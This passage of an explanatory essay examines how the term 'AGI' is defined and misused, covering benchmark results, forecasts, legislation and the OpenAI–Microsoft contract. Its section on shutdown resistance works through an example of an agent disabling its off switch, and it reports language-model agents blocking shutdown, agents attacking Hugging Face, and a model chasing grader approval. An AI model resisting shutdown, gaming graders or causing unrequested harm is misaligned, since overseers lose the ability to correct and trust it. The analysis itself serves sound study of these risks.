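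ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, its word for scaffolds. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write after each move. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each answer:

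| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column. Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points in the standard harness, but made almost no difference when the reasoning was preserved. Astra could evidently work out the games, but its notes often didn't preserve what it had worked out. The second harness keeps the reasoning and also compresses the conversation, so we can't tell from these results how much each feature helped.

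Each figure measures a model and a scaffold together, just as a secretary's typing speed depends partly on the keyboard. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. But the other score is a better guide to what a customer could get Astra to do. The harness behind that score is also closer to the conditions for the human players, who didn't forget their reasoning after every move. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in that harness at maximum effort.

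A third setup let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze with guards, it started with a program to find a route, then added others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and doesn't compare them with the human baseline.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Chollet's view of intelligence. By that definition, Astra's result is a large step, because the games were new to it and it learned them quickly. But the definition covers any skill, and the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike nursing a patient or running a school. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

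The test measures agency as well as learning, because a system that waited for instructions would never start playing. Astra had to find the goal of each game for itself and change its plans as it discovered more. But the designers had built a goal into each game, so a high score doesn't show that Astra would pursue anything after the game ended.

### Superhuman at some things

One clear failure is enough to show that a system isn't consistently superhuman. Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did, but that it did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark. This is only one person's impression, but a system that was superhuman at everything would presumably have surprised him.

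Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was more capable but still uneven. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that it surpassed top human intelligence "in some domains". Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that it could solve extremely hard problems but found it very bad at judging what the user wanted. It tended to pursue whatever an automated grader would rate highly. An assistant that can prove a theorem but keeps misunderstanding simple requests is superhuman at only part of its job.

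On 20 November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians had worked on since the nineteenth century. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he didn't say which model he meant or offer specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours, and that robots couldn't match an eight-year-old.

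Neither argument settles the question under Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. One extraordinary proof covers only one domain, and a system could excel in "virtually all" domains without being able to drive. LeCun's better point is that AI systems still can't do many things and need a lot of practice, but this is partly a point about learning. One reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) objected that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. Under Chollet's formula, those years would count as priors, which would make the comparison less unfavourable to the machine.

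### Work, growth and inner life

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most paid work better than people. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the claims about Astra have serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions. The charter's definition includes physical jobs, and the results above don't come close to covering most paid work. They also don't show that Astra could pass the test Fridman gave Huang. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that this remains hypothetical until someone builds a billion-dollar business with an AI model, or an agent builds one alone.

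Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, uses real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to judge whether people expect AGI. He argues that if people expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, but he attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres, and Astra's release added little. He also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

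This is evidence about how investors expect AI to affect growth, which is a separate question from whether an AI is general. A company could own a machine that matched a graduate at every mental task, but growth might hardly change if the machine cost more to run than the graduate's salary. Investors could also be wrong about growth.

A chief executive writing on Mondaq divided AGI into four thresholds and judged each separately. The executive concluded that AI had reached the threshold for reasoning and was making progress on acting in the world, but had not reached the thresholds for inner experience or moral and social behaviour. The verdict on inner experience is the least secure, because it rests largely on a general view of how language models work and on questioning the models. Still, judging the thresholds separately is sensible, because a reader can accept one verdict and dispute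 another.

### Forecasts of different events

When two forecasters give dates twenty years apart, they may expect AI to progress at very different speeds, or they may be predicting different events. Four well-known sets of forecasts use different definitions:

- Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". The dates below come from its list of questions in July 2026.
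- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the views of invited experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.
- AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.
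- The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts an "automated coder". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) revised its forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test and a test of ambiguous pronouns, does well in the maths section of a US college entrance exam, and learns a hard Atari game from under 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
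| AI Futures Project, "automated coder" | AI could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project | Between about 2028 and 2032, depending on the forecaster and the edition |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a model car, answers exam questions in dozens of subjects and solves programming problems | October 2032 |
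| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

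Most of these dates could be right at once. An AI could write all of a company's code in 2029, assemble a model car in 2032 and still be worse than the best tenth of barristers, therapists and diplomats until 2050. Someone who expected this could truthfully say that AGI was three years away or more than twenty, depending on the definition.

The spread can't measure the effect of definitions, because the forecasters differ too. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, the Forecasting Research Institute chooses whom to invite, and AI Impacts asked people who had published at major AI conferences. The forecasts also depend on different conditions. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or nearer 40% than 50%.

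The two Metaculus questions give a cleaner comparison because the forecasts come from the same website at the same time, and the questions drew similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900). The forecast date for the stricter question is about four years later. Many people probably answered both, but the two groups aren't identical, so some of the gap may still come from who answered.

AI Impacts provides the best evidence. It assigned the two questions at random within one survey, so both groups of respondents should have had similar views about AI, but their middle dates were 69 years apart. The two definitions also hardly differ in substance. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers expected that to come decades later.

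A difference in strictness can't explain a gap in that direction. The wording probably affected what people imagined. The survey asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before it asked about full automation, and it may be easier to think of obstacles to replacing a surgeon than to performing "every task". Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest it may be an effect of framing. The survey shows that a change in wording can move a forecast by decades, even when the event is almost the same. The 69-year gap within this one survey is most of the 88-year range of dates in the table.

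Definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. In AI Impacts' surveys, the middle date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, although the definition hadn't changed. The 2023 survey predates GPT-5 and Astra, so a new one might give earlier dates still. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters, who considered the same definition at the same time, gave dates only three years apart.

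Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast too. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he suggested around 2030. He later said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If he meant the same thing by AGI throughout, he must have come to expect faster progress. He also admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

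Hassabis thinks current models still lack continuous learning, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. Brockman calls them "jagged", and acknowledged in the spring that they struggled with some very basic tasks. The two may therefore agree about much of what the models can do, but Brockman is willing to call an uneven system AGI, while Hassabis wants these problems solved first.

Forecasts of particular abilities avoid much of this confusion. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists older forecasts, including 2037 for AI to prove new theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals, and 2032 for it to play a randomly chosen game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes. If mathematicians confirm either of the proofs announced in 2026, the 2037 forecast was more than ten years too late. People could agree on that without deciding whether the system that found the proof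 was an AGI.

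## How the ambiguity spoils arguments about danger, and rules

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI that doesn't define the term. An argument about danger can go wrong more seriously, because if a word changes meaning halfway through, true statements can lead to a false conclusion. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. For example, a doctor can prescribe antibiotics, and a woman with a doctorate in medieval history is a doctor, but it doesn't follow that she can prescribe them. "Doctor" means a physician in the first statement and anyone with a doctorate in the second.

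The argument "AGI is dangerous, and this model is AGI, so this model is dangerous" has the same form. Whether it contains the same mistake depends on which properties make a system dangerous.

### What a system needs in order to resist shutdown

The 2023 forum answer was about machines that resist shutdown, and the argument for expecting this predates modern chatbots. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. It would resist shutdown because it could work out that it can't win games while it is off, even if it had no fear of death. Bostrom later generalized the argument. He described staying in operation and gaining resources as instrumental goals, which are useful as steps towards other goals. Because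 these two help with a very wide range of final goals, we can expect a capable agent to pursue them even if we don't know its final goal.

The table applies the argument's four premises to a chess engine, the hypothetical machine that answers questions in every field but does nothing between questions, and a general agent midway through a month-long project.

| Premise | What it requires | Chess engine | Answer machine | General agent |
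|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a goal | Agency | Yes, on the board | No | Yes |
| Shutdown would prevent it from reaching the goal | A goal that is unfinished and that nobody else will finish | Yes | No goal to prevent | Usually |
| It understands this | Capability: knowledge of itself and of how people could switch it off | No | It could explain this if asked | Probably |
| It can do something about it | Capability, and access to the right tools | No | Only through its answers | Depends on its tools and permissions |

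Omohundro's robot differs from an ordinary chess engine in the third premise. The engine's search covers only chess positions, so it would not respond to someone reaching for the plug. The robot has a narrow goal but a broad understanding that includes plugs, people and other computers.

None of the premises strictly requires generality. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learns by trial and error and gets a reward for every square metre it cleans. If its owner often switches it off when it passes the sofa, it may learn to avoid the sofa while the owner is sitting there, and to go back once the owner stops interfering. But it has learned about only one way of losing power, in one living room, and the owner could still cut off the electricity to its charger. A general system might have information about chargers, spare batteries and the owner's working hours without having encountered any of them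 in practice. Generality therefore makes the third and fourth premises much more likely to be true, but it doesn't supply the goal in the first.

Even if all four premises are true, an agent will resist shutdown only if it expects a better result from resisting. Suppose an agent values a finished project at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, and it will finish unless someone shuts it down, which has a 20% chance of happening. Disabling the switch would remove that chance but add a 5% risk of ruining the project. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 and disabling it is worth 0.95, so the agent disables it. If the chance of shutdown were only 2%, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.98, so the agent would leave it alone.

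Designers could also change what the agent values. If it valued stopping on request at 1, the same as finishing, leaving the switch alone would be worth 1, more than disabling it. However, such an agent would have a reason to get itself switched off whenever the project looked likely to fail. *Corrigibility* (2015), a MIRI paper by Soares and colleagues, describes this problem. The argument therefore has an unstated fifth premise, that the agent doesn't value anything else enough to outweigh its reason to resist.

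In several tests since 2025, agents built on language models have blocked a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a task.

### The same mistake in two directions

Imagine someone who reads in 2023 that AGI could escape human control, and then reads the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that language models are already AGI. The reader concludes that a chatbot could escape human control. The mistake becomes visible if "AGI" keeps one meaning throughout:

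| Meaning of "AGI" | "AGI could escape human control" | "This chatbot is AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| A system that can do a wide range of tasks | Breadth alone gives no reason to think so | True |
| A superintelligent agent | Plausible, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave | False |

Each premise is plausible under one meaning of "AGI", but no single meaning makes both plausible. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did something harmful that nobody had asked for, and the record of their actions is the evidence for this, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

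The opposite mistake is to argue that because a particular model is AGI and harmless, the warnings about AGI were wrong. This is like deciding that big cats aren't dangerous after living with a house cat. If the warnings used "AGI" to mean superintelligent agents, a well-behaved chatbot is very little evidence against them.

This second argument is sometimes reasonable, because some people did expect breadth to be enough. The reply about the G in AGI, in the same forum thread, predicted that a general system would seek more abilities whenever a task was too hard for it. A broad model that just tells the user it can't do the task is evidence against that prediction. Judging whether a warning has failed therefore requires finding out what kind of system it was about, which is hard when the warning only uses the word "AGI".

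### Should the definition include most people?

A LessWrong post, *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, describes a related mistake. Many definitions require an AGI to do anything that a human can do on a computer. Almost everyone would fail this test, because "a human" includes Einstein. People then describe AGI as the point at which machines reach the human level, meaning the level of an ordinary person, but add that it must be far away because current models can't do things that only geniuses can do. In that second claim, "human level" means the level of the best person in every field.

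The post calls a system a "baby AGI" if it can solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. By this standard, its author thought, AGI already existed. The post reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for systems that match or exceed the best people. The author worries that a very strict definition of AGI makes people complacent, because if everyone keeps repeating that each new system isn't AGI, they may not notice how close a dangerous one is.

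One commenter took the opposite view, that a definition is bad if it includes most humans. The commenter argued that most people can't do the things that make humanity powerful, so a machine with ordinary abilities has little to do with the dangers discussed in Bostrom's book. People have also read for years that AGI will kill everyone, so they will naturally think of the machine in those warnings if someone calls a current model AGI.

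Critics of the term "AGI" replied that those warnings were about superintelligence (ASI). It is the subject of Bostrom's book, and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, attributes human extinction to it. The critics asked for examples of credible people who had warned of extinction from AGI specifically, and saw little reason to keep using a muddled term just because people were used to it.

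One such example is Yudkowsky's best-known list of reasons to expect disaster, which he called *AGI Ruin* (2022), although the machine it describes is far more capable than an average person. The commenter is therefore right that many readers connect "AGI" with extinction, and the counter-reply is right that the danger in these warnings comes from systems much stronger than a baby AGI. The two sides disagree about what readers will think of when they see the word, though they seem to agree about which machines would be dangerous.

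The post also makes the danger depend on whether an ASI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This assumes that the ASI is an agent. A reader who remembers only that ASI is dangerous and AGI isn't would miss that assumption and think the answer machine is as dangerous as a superintelligent agent.

Another comment on the post helps explain why people tolerated the ambiguity for so long. They had expected that a system that could do as many things as GPT could also do everything else people do on a computer. Instead, GPT could analyse differential equations better than most mathematics graduates and still fail to cite a reference correctly. As long as people expected breadth, reliability and superhuman skill to arrive at about the same time, it hardly mattered which of them "AGI" meant.

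### Harm without agency, and harm without breadth

According to the forum answer, agency makes the difference, not generality. This is largely right for resistance to shutdown, since that argument applies only to a system with a goal. It would be wrong as a claim about danger in general.

A general tool with no goals can help people do terrible things. Someone who wants to empty pensioners' bank accounts could ask the answer machine to write convincing letters from a bank, explain how banks detect fraud and suggest how to hide the money. The machine wouldn't be trying to get the money, and anyone with access to its switch could easily turn it off. Its breadth matters because the fraud requires some knowledge of psychology, banking and law, and its performance matters because bad advice would get the thief caught.

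A narrow agent can also do harm. Suppose a power company uses a program to sell its electricity, and the program learns by trial and error that withholding some on cold evenings raises the price. The program has no information about hospitals or elderly people in unheated flats. It is an agent with respect to revenue by the causal test, because it would stop withholding electricity if doing so no longer raised the price. It wouldn't resist being shut down, but people may not think to do so until after a cold winter.

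Agency without much ability is rarely a threat to human control. A guard dog has a goal and may resist being confined, but its owner can still lock it in. Bengio and colleagues argued in their proposal for Scientist AI that a system could escape human control only if it had intelligence, ways to act and a goal.

Agency also makes misuse easier. A thief who uses the answer machine still has to send the letters, answer the victims' questions and move the money. A general agent could do all of this for thousands of victims at once, even if it had no goal except the one the thief gave it. So a developer who keeps agency out of a model removes the danger of a machine with its own plans, but only some of the danger from criminals.

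### Breadth and autonomy in the EU's AI Act

A rule aimed at one of these dangers has to identify the systems that could cause it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids the word AGI and defines models and systems separately.

A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition covers both range and performance, though "competently" is vague. It doesn't mention goals or autonomy, so a model that only answers questions and one that can work unattended for days both qualify if they are equally broad.

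An AI system is a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings, and it does this for "explicit or implicit objectives". These phrases exclude very little, although they sound closer to agency. A spam filter that learns from examples has an objective in this sense because its makers want it to catch spam, and it needs no agency for that. The definition doesn't require breadth either, so it includes both the electricity-selling program and a general assistant.

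Both definitions make sense for the duties attached to them. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and give information to companies that build products with them. These duties suit broad models because nobody can list in advance everything other companies will do with them. For AI systems, the strictest duties depend mainly on use, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit, and a bad decision can harm an applicant whether or not the program that made it is an agent.

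Neither definition identifies the systems most likely to escape human control. The Act partly addresses this with a further category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training computation is a rough guide to how capable a model is, but gives little indication of what it does with its abilities. However, an annex lets regulators consider other evidence when classifying a model, including its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act therefore lists separately several of the properties that the term "AGI" combines.

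### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows what can happen when a legal agreement depends on the word "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' statements about the agreement. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, an amount that Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* also links to the question of what AGI means. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself.

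The definition in OpenAI's charter was a poor basis for a contract. The earlier problems with "highly autonomous", "outperform" and "most" suggest that two companies could examine the same system and honestly disagree about whether it qualified. OpenAI and Microsoft also had reasons to disagree, since OpenAI would keep more of its technology if it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep more of its rights if OpenAI hadn't.

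In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year set a financial test for AGI. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, it would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it doesn't require any particular breadth, ability to learn or agency. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow program that places advertisements, while a system that matched people at every intellectual task might earn almost nothing if competitors gave similar systems away.

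The agreement changed again in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and remain the only cloud provider through which programmers could connect to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

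Appointing a panel settles who decides, but its members would still need a definition to apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish the definition.

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. The announcement, as he quotes it, doesn't explicitly abolish the clause, but the terms now depend on dates and a sum of money instead of an uncertain event.

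Brockman later supported this reading. At the Astra briefing in September, a reporter asked whether he was officially declaring AGI. He answered that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept connected with OpenAI's mission, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The article also reports that, about a week earlier, Altman had said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, and that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, thought it had come 80% of the way. Which of the three was right would have mattered legally to Microsoft under the older terms, but under the April terms their disagreement doesn't change what either company owes the other.

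### "Super intelligence" as a government term

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new term already had a much stronger established meaning, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which includes the order's full text, explains that the change is meant to improve public opinion of the technology. It cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI.

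The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever an existing federal law means by "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that law's definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and so influence real or virtual environments. The definition doesn't require breadth, agency or even average human skill, so a program that sorts junk mail counts as "Super Intelligence" under the order.

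For Bostrom, by contrast, a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Someone who confused the two meanings could conclude that warnings about superintelligence were foolish, because government offices have used super intelligence for years to filter spam. And if Congress banned the development of superintelligence, as some campaigners want, a law that used the order's definition would ban spam filters too.

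The definition may change, because the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section. That section refers to systems that do far more than imitate or automate separate aspects of human intelligence, and that increasingly amplify human ingenuity. It specifies no level of skill and lists no tasks, so it would be hard to turn into a test.

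The order has little legal effect for now because it binds only the executive branch. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that agencies will use one term in their own documents while the laws they administer use another. Trump has since announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and might be challenged on free-speech grounds. Such a rule could mislead investors, because a company that used a simple program to forecast demand for umbrellas might have to tell its shareholders that it relied on super intelligence.

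On the day Trump signed the order, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. The long quotations in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain no definition of "super intelligence". The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", a common term for the most advanced models. The order's definition doesn't automatically carry over to the accord, because it applies only for the purposes of the order. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order doesn't refer to the accord.

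The vague title causes few problems here, because the commitments are more specific. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board are supposed to check this. An auditor can investigate whether a model broke into a system without first deciding whether the model is superintelligent. It is harder to decide which models count as "frontier", since a company could argue that last year's model no longer does.

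On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The name alone doesn't show whether the force covers one hypothetical kind of machine or all of AI.

### Rules that name what a system can do

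Lawmakers can avoid much of this trouble by naming the harm they want to prevent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, by doing one of three things:

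- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model could give expert help with a weapon without being an agent, since a user who wants the weapon can supply the goal. A model that evades control would usually be an agent, although a program that copied itself because of a simple fault could also escape control. The law covers both misuse and loss of control without anyone having to decide whether either model is an AGI.

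The law does use generality to limit which models it covers. A frontier model must be broadly trained, designed for general use, and trained with more than 10^26 operations. This excludes small companies and narrow programs, including the electricity-selling program, even if that program caused a billion dollars of damage. Other laws, such as those on market manipulation, would have to cover it.

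The result of a test for a named capability can depend on the scaffold, as Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 did. A developer who tests a model without tools may conclude that it can't carry out a cyberattack, but a customer may later give it tools that make one possible. A regulator would therefore have to specify the tools and computing time as well as the task.

A list of named dangers can also leave out one that nobody has thought of, and this is more likely the more kinds of task a system can do. That is a good argument for basic duties that apply to all very general models, such as documentation and accident reporting. But those duties should depend on measured breadth and skill, and separate tests should examine what the system does when it has a goal, the tools to pursue it and an opportunity to go beyond its instructions.

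## Whether to drop, define, replace or keep the word

The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI do not use the term "AGI", but researchers, investors and journalists still use it every day. Many of them agree that it causes confusion but disagree about whether to drop it, define it, replace it or put up with it.

### Drop it

Toner accepts vague words such as "justice" and "love" because a listener knows roughly what the speaker means. She compares AGI to a cloud, which people can easily point to from far away but not from inside. Similarly, the word "AGI" is useful while the technology is far off, but people need more specific terms once it is close.

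Toner thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud because their abilities are so uneven. If AI had progressed evenly, from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's and then a person's, it might have met every definition of AGI at about the same time. Instead, a system can meet one definition years before another. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was at least a decade away. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways.

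She advises anyone who expects AGI to transform the world to name the milestone that would cause this and explain why. For example, fully automated AI research could make AI improve much faster, and AI as adaptable as people could cause huge job losses. People who mean only that AI will get much better can say so, or talk about "superintelligence", which she thinks is still far enough in the future for the word to be useful. One reader replied that people were already giving that word misleading definitions too. The US order that applies "Super Intelligence" to spam filters suggests the reader was right.

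In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) tries several definitions of AGI and finds a problem with each. AGI can't mean a system that solves every possible problem. By the No Free Lunch theorem, every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that is good at some must be bad at others. Limiting AGI to the kinds of thinking people are good at doesn't help much, because nobody has settled whether that includes tying shoelaces, falling in love or being a good friend.

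Togelius thinks the most defensible definition is a system that can do about 90% of economically important tasks, apart from physical ones, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. But technology changes which tasks are important. Highly trained monks once copied books by hand, until the printing press took over. By this definition, he says, civilisation has already reached AGI several times. He considers two repairs:

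- Count only the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. This works, but AGI will mean something else next year.
- Count all the tasks that will ever become valuable. Nobody could test this without waiting decades to see what people end up doing.

The dated definition is better than he suggests. Statisticians get a useful measure of inflation from a list of goods, even though they revise the list as people's shopping changes. But people who talk about AGI rarely give a date, so his complaint about how they use the word is fair. He also objects that the word makes AGI sound like a single event that divides history. Anyone who believes AGI will be such an event should argue for that separately.

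Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that the idea of AGI makes worse. Three concern hidden values, misplaced incentives and the exclusion of people and disciplines from decisions about research. The other three concern meaning and generality:

- Illusion of Consensus. People use the same word and assume that they share a goal, so they never discuss their disagreement.
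- Supercharging Bad Science. A vague claim is hard to refute. If researchers don't say in advance what "imagination" or "understanding" would look like in a model, they can present almost any result as evidence of it.
- Generality Debt. Developers rely on a system's supposed generality to postpone decisions about what it should do. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts.

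A company that sells a hospital a "general" assistant might put off deciding whether it should read X-rays, work in Portuguese or cope with an unfamiliar disease, leaving nurses to find out on the ward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by generality, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, success on material that was not in the training data, and results that surprise people. A system could easily have one of these without another.

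"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps it describes. But it argues that people want AGI as a goal because it would unite the whole field, whereas the paper favours many specific goals. It also doubts that careful definitions can remove the word's utopian and dystopian associations. These objections are stronger against organising research around AGI than against using the word to describe a system. Researchers who state which kind of generality they mean, and measure it, have already solved much of the problem of leaving "general" undefined.

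Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released this substance, until they found that they could explain burning better with oxygen. According to the blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, Vallor thinks scientists can likewise explain more by studying separate capabilities than by looking for one general intelligence.

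The comparison is fair if general intelligence means a single hidden cause of every ability. It is weaker if generality means a pattern in results, such as the evenness that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured, because their formula doesn't require a single cause inside the system.

The blog post accepts Vallor's point about science but defends AGI as the name of a product. A word processor also combines many separate capabilities, and nobody has a scientific theory of word processing. Yet people know roughly what a word processor is, and it transformed secretarial work without doing everything a secretary did. AGI could similarly mean a machine that does enough intellectual work for employers to use it instead of hiring people.

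This is the best reason not to drop the word, since people will want a name for such a machine even if its abilities have no common cause. People also find the word hard to give up. Milan observes in *AGI considered harmful* that it has become normal to say AGI is poorly specified and then discuss when it will arrive.

### Define it

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recommends that the term "AGI" usually come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark". It describes a panel that included Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, where one person said that AGI might never happen and another said it already had.

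In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says that other people have changed their standards for AGI but he hasn't. He still requires AI to be flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. Keeping the same wording makes it harder to change the standard unnoticed, but his wording doesn't specify which humans to compare AI with.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for judging definitions instead of adding another one. It is meant for disputes in which someone has to give a public verdict, such as whether a regulation now applies:

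1. Identify what the definition counts as success, such as good results on tasks, replacing workers or learning efficiently.
2. Rate the definition low, partial or high on five criteria. It should lead to a test whose result competent people would accept, require breadth across domains chosen in advance, say whether autonomy is necessary, specify the standard of comparison, and keep the same meaning over time.
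3. Record who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who can change the rules.
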